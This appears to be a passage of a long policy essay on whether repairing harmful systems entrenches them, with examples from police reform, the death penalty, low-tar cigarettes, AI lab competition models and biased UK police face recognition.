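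Abolitionists make the same complaint about police reform. The organisers of 8toAbolition accused a rival campaign, 8 Can't Wait, of misleading people who had just become open to abolition. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition criticises New York City's POST Act, a June 2020 law that has the police write their own policies for surveillance technologies and audit the effects. In the Coalition's view, reformers settled for the easiest available win during a mass movement, and within months the law's supporters were calling it weak. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the city would otherwise have passed a stronger law.

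Repair work also diverts effort only if that effort would otherwise have gone to something better. A statistician who enjoys inventing fairness measures probably wouldn't have spent the time organising for a ban. It would be evidence of diversion if campaigns for a ban lost volunteers, donations or news coverage when a repair became available, and the same people joined the campaign for the repair.

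People who set out to fix a system can also come to oppose it. The Pretrial Justice Institute championed risk scores for years and then, in February 2020, announced that the scores could "no longer be a part of our solution". Akbar (2020), in *An Abolitionist Horizon for (Police) Reform*, quotes Rachel Herzing, a cofounder of Critical Resistance: "We used to think that if we improved policing we could escape its violence". Working on a repair may lead some people to ask whether the system should exist.

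### Non-reformist reform

Most abolitionists support some partial measures, so they need a way to tell the good ones from the bad. Many use a distinction from the social philosopher André Gorz, whose *A Strategy for Labor* appeared in French in 1964 and in English in 1967 (Democracy Uprising, *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution*, 2021). Gorz calls a reform "reformist" if it limits its aims to what is practical within the existing system. The aims of a "non-reformist" reform are based on what people need and what would have to change to provide it.

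Gorz's distinction depends on how the reformer thinks, which makes it hard to apply to a finished proposal. Critical Resistance turned it into a checklist in the chart *Reformist Reforms vs. Abolitionist Steps in Policing*. Its criteria are whether a measure reduces police funding, challenges the idea that police increase safety, reduces the tools and tactics police have, and reduces the scale of policing. Capping overtime pay and shrinking the force pass, but body cameras, extra training and prosecuting officers who kill do not.

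The chart's questions distinguish fairly well between two common proposals for face recognition, although the chart doesn't cover that technology. One is to retrain the software on a more diverse set of faces. The other is a rule that police may search only for people wanted for violent crimes.

| Does it... | A more diverse training set | A limit on who may be searched for |
|---|---|---|
| reduce police funding? | No. Collecting the data costs money. | Probably not, unless police pay by the search. |
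| challenge the idea that police increase safety? | No. It treats errors as the problem. | Only partly. It accepts that some searches are worthwhile. |
| reduce police tools and tactics? | No. The tool works on more people. | Yes. Police lose some of its uses. |
| reduce the scale of policing? | No, and it may increase it. | Yes, if police now run the searches it forbids. |

The training set fails every question in the chart, while the limit on searches passes two, one of them conditionally. If police already search only for violent suspects, the limit doesn't restrict them any further, and they gain a policy to show to critics. The chart has no method for adding up a mixed result. It also has no question about whether a measure would spare anybody harm now, so a repair that prevented a hundred false arrests would score the same as one that prevented none.

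In *Data Science as Political Action* (2018, later revised), Green applies Gorz's idea to computing by comparing data scientists' usual approach to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the step that brings the largest immediate improvement. Such an algorithm can get stuck at a solution that no small step improves, even when a much better one exists. For example, risk scores and the abolition of pretrial detention both respond to the injustice of cash bail, but perfecting the scores improves the choice of whom to detain and will not lead to abolition. Green cites a poll in which 71% of New York voters supported ending pretrial jail for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies as evidence that the larger change is not a fantasy.

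The analogy explains how a series of repairs can miss a better option, but it doesn't show that repairs make that option harder to reach, because the walker can always come back down. Green supports that second claim by arguing that repairs legitimize the system and that officials take credit for reform while blocking larger changes.

### Objections to the distinction

In *Reforming Abolition*, the law professor Daniel Fryer doubts that anyone can distinguish reformist from non-reformist reforms. Fryer points out that ending cash bail attacks pretrial detention, but might also make the system look fairer when it imprisons people after conviction. Anything short of abolition could legitimize what remains, and any small reform could also bring people into a movement for a larger one. Without evidence about which effect is stronger, calling a reform non-reformist is little more than a guess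 about its consequences.

Fryer's other objection is that people in prison bear the consequences of the guess. California's Proposition 47 reclassified some felonies as misdemeanours, and within three years courts had resentenced and released almost 4,700 people. The abolitionist Ruth Wilson Gilmore opposed it. Fryer reports the argument that such measures reinforce the idea that other prisoners deserve to be in prison. This effect might be real, but it would have to keep a great many people in prison to outweigh the 4,700 releases, and nobody seems to have measured it.

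The philosopher Tommie Shelby raises a more basic difficulty. In *The Idea of Prison Abolition* (2022), he rejects prison abolition but calls for society to "abolish the ghetto", and he observes that many reformers also want policing and imprisonment to change radically. So wanting radical change doesn't commit anyone to opposing reform. Entrenchment is bad only if the entrenched practice ought to end, and someone who thinks a drastically reformed prison could be just would welcome reforms that made it last. This objection has less force against abolitionists who have an independent argument that the practice is wrong, but they can't use entrenchment in place of that argument.

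### Repairs that wear a practice down

On the rival view, a repair can weaken a practice by making each use more expensive and giving people the time and means to find its faults. The longest test of both views is the American death penalty, which the Supreme Court has been trying to repair for about fifty years.

Civil rights lawyers had brought executions to a halt by 1967. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down the existing death penalty laws, largely because they gave juries no guidance about whom to sentence to death. States wrote new laws, and in 1976 the Court upheld those that reserved the death penalty for murders with specified aggravating features. The Court also required juries to consider each defendant's circumstances. Other Western democracies were abolishing the death penalty in these decades, while the United States kept and regulated it.

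Two decades later, the law professors Carol and Jordan Steiker argued that this had been a mistake. *Sober Second Thoughts* (Steiker and Steiker, 1995) called the death penalty "both over- and under-regulated" because the rules were extremely complicated but demanded little of the states. They later restated the argument, saying that the rules did little about arbitrary and racially biased sentencing while reassuring people that judges had it under control. The Court had said that the Constitution allowed executions, which many people took as approval. It also overturned so many sentences that the system seemed too strict. Governors granted mercy less often and left it to the courts to catch unjust executions, but the courts seldom asked whether a particular execution was deserved.

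The numbers fitted the argument at the time. Courts imposed an average of 314 death sentences a year from 1994 to 1996, and executions peaked at 98 in 1999. Then both fell. Steiker and Steiker (2012), in *Entrenchment and/or Destabilization?*, concluded that the reforms they had blamed for entrenching the death penalty were now helping to undermine it:

- Years of appeals separated sentence from execution, where there had once been weeks or months. The delay weakened the case for deterrence and gave lawyers time to prove that some condemned prisoners were innocent.
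- The new rules created work for specialist defence lawyers. Their number grew from a couple of dozen to hundreds, and they shared arguments and training.
- Defence teams began to investigate a defendant's whole life, which persuaded juries to spare even notorious killers and made trials far more expensive.
- Death row filled up. In 2010 California was spending about $100,000 a year more on each condemned prisoner than on an ordinary one.

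The decline continued. *Capital Punishment at a Constitutional Crossroads* (Steiker and Steiker, 2026) reports 21 new death sentences in 2022 and 26 in 2024. Executions averaged 27 a year in the decade before 2022 and numbered 25 in 2024, then rose substantially in 2025. Eleven states abolished the death penalty between 2003 and 2022.

### How much the regulation explains

An explanation that uses the same reforms to account for both the rise and the fall of the death penalty should arouse some suspicion. The Steikers explain the order of events by saying that the Court's approval took effect at once, while the costs took decades to arrive. Many states barely paid for capital defence until the 1990s, and the Court first overturned a death sentence because of poor defence work in 2000. But the Steikers worked this out after the fall had begun, and the forecasts they published in 2003 were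 too cautious. They expected five states to abolish the death penalty and 54 executions a year in the decade before 2022, twice the actual number of executions. If two of the leading experts on a practice can't predict how its reforms will play out, a campaigner should be modest about predicting what a repair to a new technology will do.

Rising violent crime also helped to revive the death penalty in the 1970s. Falling crime can't explain all of the later decline in death sentences, because death sentences per murder fell too. DNA testing exposed wrongful convictions. Steiker and Steiker think the most important single cause of the decline was probably life imprisonment without parole, which states adopted mainly to be tougher on crime.

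The abolitionist organiser Mariame Kaba calls commuting death sentences to life without parole a perfect example of a reformist reform, because it makes people less likely ever to leave prison. Kaba may well be right about prisons, but life without parole probably also did more than anything else to shrink the death penalty. A reform can weaken one practice while entrenching another, so anyone who claims that a reform entrenches a system has to specify which practice they mean.

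The regulation also failed to do what the Court intended. At the time of an article summarised in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Law Reviews The American Experiment with Capital Punishment*, Texas and Virginia had carried out 620 executions, almost half of the modern total. California and Pennsylvania had sentenced more people to death but executed 16. In the Steikers' words, regulation had replaced "a lottery for death sentences with a lottery for executions". The repair probably helped to prolong the practice for a generation and then probably helped to reduce it, but states executed many people in the meantime.

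Steiker and Steiker expect the present Supreme Court to loosen its death penalty rules, perhaps dramatically, which may allow a cleaner test of whether those rules hold down the number of death sentences. If they do, death sentences should rise in the years after the change. If sentences stay near 25 a year, juries, prosecutors and the alternative of life without parole matter more than the rules.

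### Which repairs raise the cost

Older death penalty reforms made executions easier to tolerate without giving anyone new grounds or new money to fight them. From the 1830s, states moved hangings inside prison walls, and they later replaced the rope with the electric chair, gas and lethal injection. The death penalty continued for generations alongside these changes. Some later opponents regretted the end of public hangings as "a bad bargain" that had placated much of the opposition. The rules after 1976, by contrast, funded lawyers whose job was to prevent each execution.

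Repairs don't always entrench a system. States chose lethal injection because it looked painless, but lawsuits over the method and trouble obtaining the drugs later delayed executions and raised their cost. An 1889 Minnesota law hid executions from the public and restricted what newspapers could print about them. Then a sheriff misjudged the length of the rope at a hanging, newspapers reported it despite the law, and the state abolished the death penalty in 1911.

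Still, the contrast suggests asking whether a repair makes the system more or less expensive to use again, and whether it pays anyone to object. A more diverse training set lowers the cost of each correct match and provides no money for objections. A rule that police must tell defendants when face recognition identified them, and must fund an expert to challenge the match, would work more like the death penalty reforms. It might also reassure the public, as those reforms did for twenty years.

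The comparison with the death penalty fits risk scores better than face recognition. A pretrial score affects someone who is already in court, often with a lawyer, whereas police can run a face search in seconds, and most people whose faces they search will never find out. Because face recognition affects so many people so slightly, it may never produce the kind of lawyers who gradually weakened the death penalty.

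## When a repair does more harm than good: a calculation

A repair that makes each use of a system less harmful can still increase the total harm if people then use the system much more. Suppose, for simplicity, that every police face search returns a match, and that each match is either right or wrong. Then

total harm = N × [e × W + (1 − e) × R]

where N is the number of searches, e is the share that return the wrong person, W is the average harm of a wrong match, and R is the average net harm of a right one. R counts everything that follows from a right match, so it is negative if right matches do more good than harm.

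In an invented example, a police force runs 100,000 searches a year and 5% return the wrong person, giving 5,000 wrong matches and 95,000 right ones. The vendor then cuts the error rate to 0.5%, and the force trusts the software enough to triple its use. The 300,000 searches now produce 1,500 wrong matches and 298,500 right ones. For anyone who cares only about wrong matches, this is an improvement. At the new error rate, the force would have to run a million searches a year, ten times the original number, to get back to 5,000 wrong matches.

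### Agreeing on the numbers and disagreeing about the repair

Now suppose a supporter of police searches and an abolitionist both accept these figures and put the harm of a wrong match at 100 units. The supporter thinks right matches mostly help police find dangerous people, and sets R at −5. The abolitionist thinks they mostly help police control people who would be better off left alone, and sets R at +5.

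| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from wrong matches | 500,000 | 150,000 |
| Total harm, according to the supporter | 25,000 | −1,342,500 |
| Total harm, according to the abolitionist | 975,000 | 1,642,500 |

By the supporter's count, the repair turns a slightly harmful system into a very useful one, but by the abolitionist's it increases the harm by more than two-thirds. Better measurements of the error rate can't settle this, because the two disagree about what police do with correct matches. They might still have campaigned together before the repair, because even the supporter's total harm was then above zero. A force that runs no searches would score zero, if whatever it did instead were harmless.

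Someone can believe that right matches do harm and still support the repair. The repair and the extra use together remove 3,500 wrong matches and add 203,500 right ones, or about 58 right matches added for each wrong one removed. Total harm therefore rises only if a right match does more than about a fifty-eighth of the harm of a wrong one. If the force had kept running 100,000 searches, the repair would have replaced 4,500 wrong matches with right ones, and the abolitionist's total would have fallen. On the abolitionist's figures, the repair does net harm once use exceeds about 1.8 times its original level.

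### How long the system lasts

A repair can also keep a system in use for longer, so the formula needs another factor, the number of years. Suppose complaints about errors would have forced police to drop the unrepaired software after two years, while the repaired version lasts ten. The unrepaired software would have produced 10,000 wrong matches in its lifetime, and the repaired version produces 15,000. Now even someone who cares only about wrong matches has a reason to oppose the repair. In general, a repair increases lifetime wrong matches if the growth in yearly use multiplied by the growth in lifespan (here 3 × 5 = 15) exceeds the factor by which the error rate fell (here 10).

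This calculation puts numbers on the entrenchment argument, and its result depends heavily on the guess of two years. If police would have kept the unrepaired software for four years, it would have made 20,000 wrong matches, and the repair would have prevented some of them. The total also has to include mistakes made with whatever police use after they drop the software, such as witnesses' mistakes if police go back to showing them books of mugshots.

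### The version for AI safety research

Some methods for making AI safer also make it more capable, so they may reduce the risk of a catastrophe while bringing dangerous AI closer. Say that a method lowers the risk by some number of percentage points but brings dangerous AI forward by some number of days, and that each day of preparation would have lowered the risk by a further amount. The method pays if

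risk reduction > days lost × risk reduction per day of preparation

In an example with invented numbers, the method cuts the risk by one percentage point, and each day of preparation cuts it by 0.02 points. The method then lowers the overall risk as long as it takes away fewer than 50 days of preparation.

The days lost are hard to estimate for any real method, including RLHF, and the value of a day may be even harder to estimate. The economist Li Gan formally defines a similar quantity, the "value of a month". In the main scenario of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure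 to systems that are already dangerous. In this scenario the benefit outweighs the harm, and a month's delay lowers the risk by about two percentage points. At that rate, a method that cuts the risk by one point breaks even if it loses about two weeks. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the numbers as a scenario, not an estimate.

A month of delay can also have negative value. If safety knowledge didn't grow with time, delay would only prolong the exposure, and a method would look better if it hastened AI. A milder worry is that progress in alignment may depend on progress in AI, because researchers need powerful systems to study and may need their help. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) grant that slowing AI would then be less useful, since it would also slow alignment research. They still think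 that a race would make safety research less likely to work.

The formula weights every day equally, although Gan's scenario puts three-quarters of the danger in the last three months or so. It includes only one kind of catastrophe, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several, including deliberate misuse and wars to stop a rival getting powerful AI first. A training method that reduces the risk of AI escaping human control may do nothing about those, but it still uses up time in which people could have prepared for them. The formula also leaves out cures and other benefits that arrive sooner, which count in the method's favor. Finally, it treats the risk reduction as fixed, but developers may respond to a safer method by taking more risks.

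### Low-tar cigarettes

Risk compensation usually cancels only part of a safeguard's benefit. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a tool for exploring a model of AI competition, gives seatbelts and bicycle helmets as examples. Smokers of low-tar cigarettes seem to have cancelled nearly all of the benefit.

Studies in the 1950s showed that smokers were more likely to get lung cancer and that tobacco tar caused tumours in mice. Health authorities reasoned that less tar would mean less cancer, and in the 1960s they endorsed low-tar brands. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001), the tar that laboratory machines measured in American cigarettes fell by more than 60% over five decades.

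The machines took one two-second puff a minute. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the paper around the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. But smokers covered the holes with their lips or fingers, took larger and more frequent puffs, and in some cases smoked more cigarettes a day. They did this to keep up their dose of nicotine, which also kept up their dose of tar because smoke contains the two in a fairly fixed ratio. The Institute concluded that people who had chosen to switch brands showed "complete compensation" for the missing nicotine. Manufacturers had designed the cigarettes to allow this, after finding that smokers gave up brands that delivered less. When one manufacturer tested its cigarettes on smokers in 1975, the light and regular versions delivered the same tar and nicotine.

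The effect on disease was harder to establish. The American Cancer Society began two large studies, in 1959 and 1982. Smokers in the later study used brands with much lower tar ratings, yet their lung cancer risk was higher, even after researchers allowed for how much and how long they had smoked. Other studies found less lung cancer among people who smoked low-tar brands than among those who smoked other brands. The National Cancer Institute gives two reasons to doubt that the cigarettes were responsible. People who choose a low-tar brand for their health may also be more likely to quit later. And many of the studies compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day, which hides the harm if switching makes people smoke more. Overall, the Institute found no sign that fifty years of design changes had benefited public health.

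Low-tar brands may also have kept people smoking for longer. Many smokers switched to them instead of quitting, and manufacturers aimed the advertising at people who were thinking of quitting. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about puffing. A later study of Korean smokers, *The importance of the belief that “light” cigarettes are smoother*, treats it as well established that light brands are no less harmful, but refers only to "some evidence" that people switched instead of quitting.

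The deeper puffs weren't strictly risk compensation, because smokers took them to get nicotine and would have done so even if they hadn't felt safer. Switching instead of quitting fits the definition much better. The cigarettes were also safer only when a machine smoked them, so they are a poor guide to what happens after a repair that works. They are a better warning about repairs tested only under artificial conditions, such as a face matcher that makes fewer errors on a vendor's test photographs but just as many on street footage.

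### When AI companies spend safety on speed

Competition may lead AI companies to trade safety gains for performance. Modeling Cooperation describes a 2022 model by Robert Trager and four co-authors in which each company faces a trade-off between safety and performance. A safety breakthrough lets a company build an equally capable system at lower risk, or a more capable one at the old risk. Companies that want to beat their rivals will be tempted by the extra capability, and competition can eliminate the safety benefit.

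The exception is a company that is already getting as much performance as it practically can. It can't use the breakthrough to gain more performance, so the whole gain goes to safety. Oddly, this means a small safety improvement is most reliable when companies are reckless, while only a large one is sure to help if they are already fairly careful. In this model, a breakthrough can even make the world less safe, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

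Gan calculates the size of the compensation for three labs. Each wants to win a commercial prize and takes account of only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs didn't change their behaviour, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Larger improvements give similar results, with the labs' response cancelling between 26% and 34% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore remains, at least on Gan's assumptions. Holding back safety progress wouldn't make the labs more careful. When Gan makes safety research 25% less productive, waiting improves safety less, the labs race as fast as they can, and the risk rises to 89%.

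*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a different model, which gives more reason to worry. In it, two firms risk a disaster only when their AI gets ahead of a steadily advancing level of safety. If getting ahead is very dangerous, the firms can hold each other to a safe pace out of self-interest, and an all-out race is not stable. If it is only slightly dangerous, they race. A repair that made getting ahead less dangerous could therefore move the firms from a safe pace, which carries no risk in this model, to a race, which carries some. Better containment of misbehaving systems might be a repair of this kind. Research that makes the level of safety rise faster instead favours a safe pace, although it never rules out a race entirely.

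The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, additional companies shift the balance towards speed. Giving each company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether that AI is more or less dangerous depends on the number of companies. When there are only a few, they may put some of the extra resources into safety, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work. A safety method that saves a lab money or computing power might have a similar effect.

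If competition turns safety gains into speed, a safety requirement should work better alongside a limit on speed. Gan tests this in a model by making every lab raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%. Without a speed limit, the labs put the rest into capability research, and the risk falls from 75% to 54%. When the labs also agree on the common pace that is best for them as a group, the risk falls to 4%. Most of that reduction comes from the slower pace, which would lower the risk to 6% even if safety research stayed at 5%. Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model it may reduce the risk but won't slow the race.

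## Police face recognition after bias was found

Public audits have led companies to repair biased face software within about a year. British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their national search system was biased, tried a stricter setting, and went back to the old one a month later. The British case is the best current test of whether repairs make a system harder to remove, because published tests and internal police documents show what officials knew and did.

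### The audits that started the argument

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by gender and skin tone, and ran them through programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. In August 2018, about 15 months later, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the companies' current programs and through those of two companies that the earlier audit had left out. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) gives these error rates for darker-skinned women:

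| Company | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions by then, and IBM, like Microsoft, said it had broadened its training data. Amazon and Kairos make a rough comparison group. They could read about the first audit, but it hadn't named them, and in 2018 their error rates looked much like those of the named companies a year earlier. So being named probably prompted the repairs. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too.

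According to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, NIST later complained that people widely cited these results about guessing gender as evidence against face recognition algorithms, which the studies hadn't tested. When NIST published its own tests of 189 algorithms in 2019, the campaign blog Privacy SOS still traced the findings back to *Gender Shades*. NIST found group differences in identification too, so the concern about face recognition was warranted, but the confusion meant that people could mistake a repair to a gender classifier for a repair to police software.

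In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) considered ethical problems with audits like their own. Companies may improve their software only on the task that the auditor tested. Auditors also have to collect the faces of people underrepresented in the training data, which may violate the privacy of the group the audit is supposed to protect. In 2019, IBM tried to provide a more varied collection of faces by releasing about a million photographs from Flickr, but many of the people in them had never agreed to this use.

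### A stricter threshold that lasted a month

British police forces share the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. Many of the people pictured were never charged, as Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*. An officer submits a picture, often from CCTV or a phone, and software from the German company Cognitec lists the stored faces that look most like it. A trained operator and then an investigator decide whether to pursue a match. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, says in its *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system that forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month.

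Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that officials had signs of bias early on. The Home Office updated the software in 2021, and its tests the next year showed seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. In the winter of 2023, the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the system, while working to increase the number of searches significantly.

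In September 2024, police chiefs learned from the laboratory's results that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias, but recorded "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

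The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many good leads police lost. If the stricter threshold was 0.9 and police photographs were as good as the laboratory's, the software would report about 92% of true matches and no false ones. A 14% return rate would then mean that the person was in the database in about 15% of searches. The other 41 points of the original 56% would have been searches that returned only wrong faces, so police would have lost very little. But CCTV pictures are often blurred, and a blurred picture of the right person may score below a strict threshold. If this happened often, many of the lost matches were correct. Police could have checked how investigations ended in a sample of the searches that lost their matches, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

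### False positives at each setting

The public saw the figures in December 2025, in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. In 3,914 of the searches, the database held no photograph of the volunteer, so any face that the software reported was a false positive. The percentage of these searches that returned one depended heavily on the threshold:

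| Group | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.0 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 38.5 | 71.6 |
| Black men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 26.8 |
| Asian women | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 48.0 |
| Asian men | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 38.6 |
| White women | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
| White men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 |

At the 0.8 setting, the software misidentified Black women almost 100 times as often as white women, a figure reported in the press. The exact ratio is uncertain because the white women's rate is based on about one false match, but the difference between white people and the other groups is far too large to be due to chance. The ratio is also a poor measure of harm. At 0.7 it falls to about five, yet Black women fare much worse, with a wrong face in 72 of every 100 searches. At 0.8, the rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than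 for those over 41 (0.1%).

At 0.9 the false positives disappeared, but the software missed more of the people in the database, including 17% of the Black men and 1% of the Asian men. Hassein would presumably see those misses as protection from the police, while a robbery victim might see them as failures.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police use. But the Home Office does say that at the operational setting the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, this happened only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where the group differences are large. The Home Office described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", but those circumstances seem to include the setting police normally use.

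Real searches probably produce more errors than the test did at the same threshold, because the police database is about a hundred times larger and the laboratory's pictures were mostly of good quality.

A false positive in these searches harms someone in the database who resembles the person in the picture and usually belongs to the same demographic group. Who gets wrongly matched therefore also depends on whom police search for. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 37% of the wrong top matches if police searched for every group equally often, but 9% if searches followed arrest numbers. The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. But Black women account for only about 1% of the arrests in its data, so their share of the wrong matches would still be about nine times their share of arrests. White men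 account for 69% of the arrests and would make up 29% of the wrong matches.

Changing the algorithm wouldn't change whom police choose to search for. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone with a phone and search for the face on the spot. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of the people officers checked this way in 2025, but 11% of arrests and about 7% of the population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. The numbers are small, since officers checked only 271 people.

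### The replacement and the new law

On 4 December 2025 the Home Office published the laboratory's results together with plans to use face recognition more. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the ministry spent £12.6 million on the technology in the previous year and budgeted another £6.6 million for expansion. In the same announcement, the ministry opened a ten-week consultation on a new legal framework. It argued in the consultation paper that existing law didn't give police the confidence to use the technology "at a significantly greater scale", and asked whether police should be able to search passport and driving-licence photographs directly. The campaign group Big Brother Watch replied that a government that took the consultation seriously would stop police using face recognition until the consultation ended.

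The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only a week earlier. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular meetings with the ministry and the police. The APCC (2025), which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, was blunter, saying that the safeguards had been inadequate and that it was a matter of luck that nobody knew of any harm.

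By then the Home Office had bought replacement software from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers for its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Two photographs of the same person never scored below 3981 on Idemia's scale, and photographs of different people never scored above 3051. Any threshold between those scores therefore gave no errors for any group, a large improvement on the Cognitec software.

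Perfect results on 401 volunteers don't rule out errors in practice. The laboratory ran roughly 590 searches for Black women who weren't in the database. Even if those searches were independent, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about one in 200. The gap between 3051 and 3981 may also close when police search their much larger database with worse pictures.

The software also isn't fair at every setting. When the laboratory lowered the threshold until 5% of searches returned a wrong face, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so a test of this size can fail to detect a gap of nearly three to one. The fairness of other software also depends on the setting. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*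 considered three thresholds for another company's algorithm and reported no significant group differences at two of them.

The Home Office was careful about this at first. Its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test said that at some settings, performance didn't vary significantly between groups, and that police could consider changing the settings later "as a matter of operational policy". Police chiefs had already made that kind of change in October 2024.

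A smaller repair, upgrading the software, might have been possible sooner. The police database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says its upgrades since 5.5 have greatly reduced bias, but it has a commercial interest in saying so.

Eleven months later, the Home Office left out the qualification about settings. Its statement of 4 November 2026, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), described the new algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" and said forces could start using it in 2027. The ministry also promised a law requiring police to use face recognition proportionately and on the basis of intelligence, mandatory independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to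 stop a force that broke the rules. The statement also mentioned £11 million to triple the number of vans with live face recognition cameras.

Two weeks later William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometrics, broadly welcomed the plan for legislation and called the need for it urgent in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked what "proportionate" would mean in practice, who would decide whether a particular use works and is acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Until the government answers, it is hard to tell whether the law will restrict police or mainly give them clearer permission.

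### What the inspectors found

In response to the 2025 results, the Home Office had asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to examine the searches. It had also said that trained staff check every match and that forces had reissued their guidance. The inspectorate reported on 11 November 2026, a week after the ministry's statement.

Some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account. Others didn't always look for enough supporting evidence before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Staff submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The software was still more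 likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

These findings weaken the defence that human review makes the bias harmless. Police forces hadn't reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a bad match. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, reports that the inspectors found police weren't always logging their searches, which would make such cases hard to find.

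CaraComp also cites the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. At the stricter 2024 threshold, only 14% did. The two figures may not cover quite the same kinds of search, but a 74% match rate makes it very unlikely that police were using the stricter threshold. Raising the threshold would have cost almost no money, and police could have done it at any time while they waited for a new algorithm.

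### The case that face recognition works

The government argues that these systems help police catch dangerous people quickly. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying someone typically took minutes with a database search and around fourteen days without one. The factsheet also describes a man who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Police used the technology to help arrest him within 48 hours, and a court later jailed him for life. A ban would mean giving up benefits like these or finding another way to achieve them.

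Search totals don't show how often a search helps. Police Scotland got 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or about 2%, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. At that rate, the 291,341 searches would produce nearly 5,900 identifications in a year. That is a lot of suspects, but a small fraction of the searches that returned a possible match. The Scottish rate may not hold elsewhere, and police might have identified some of those people without the software.

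The government's main example of live face recognition is a pilot in Croydon, in south London, where police ran fixed cameras from October 2025 to March 2026. The Home Office reports 173 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell 21%.

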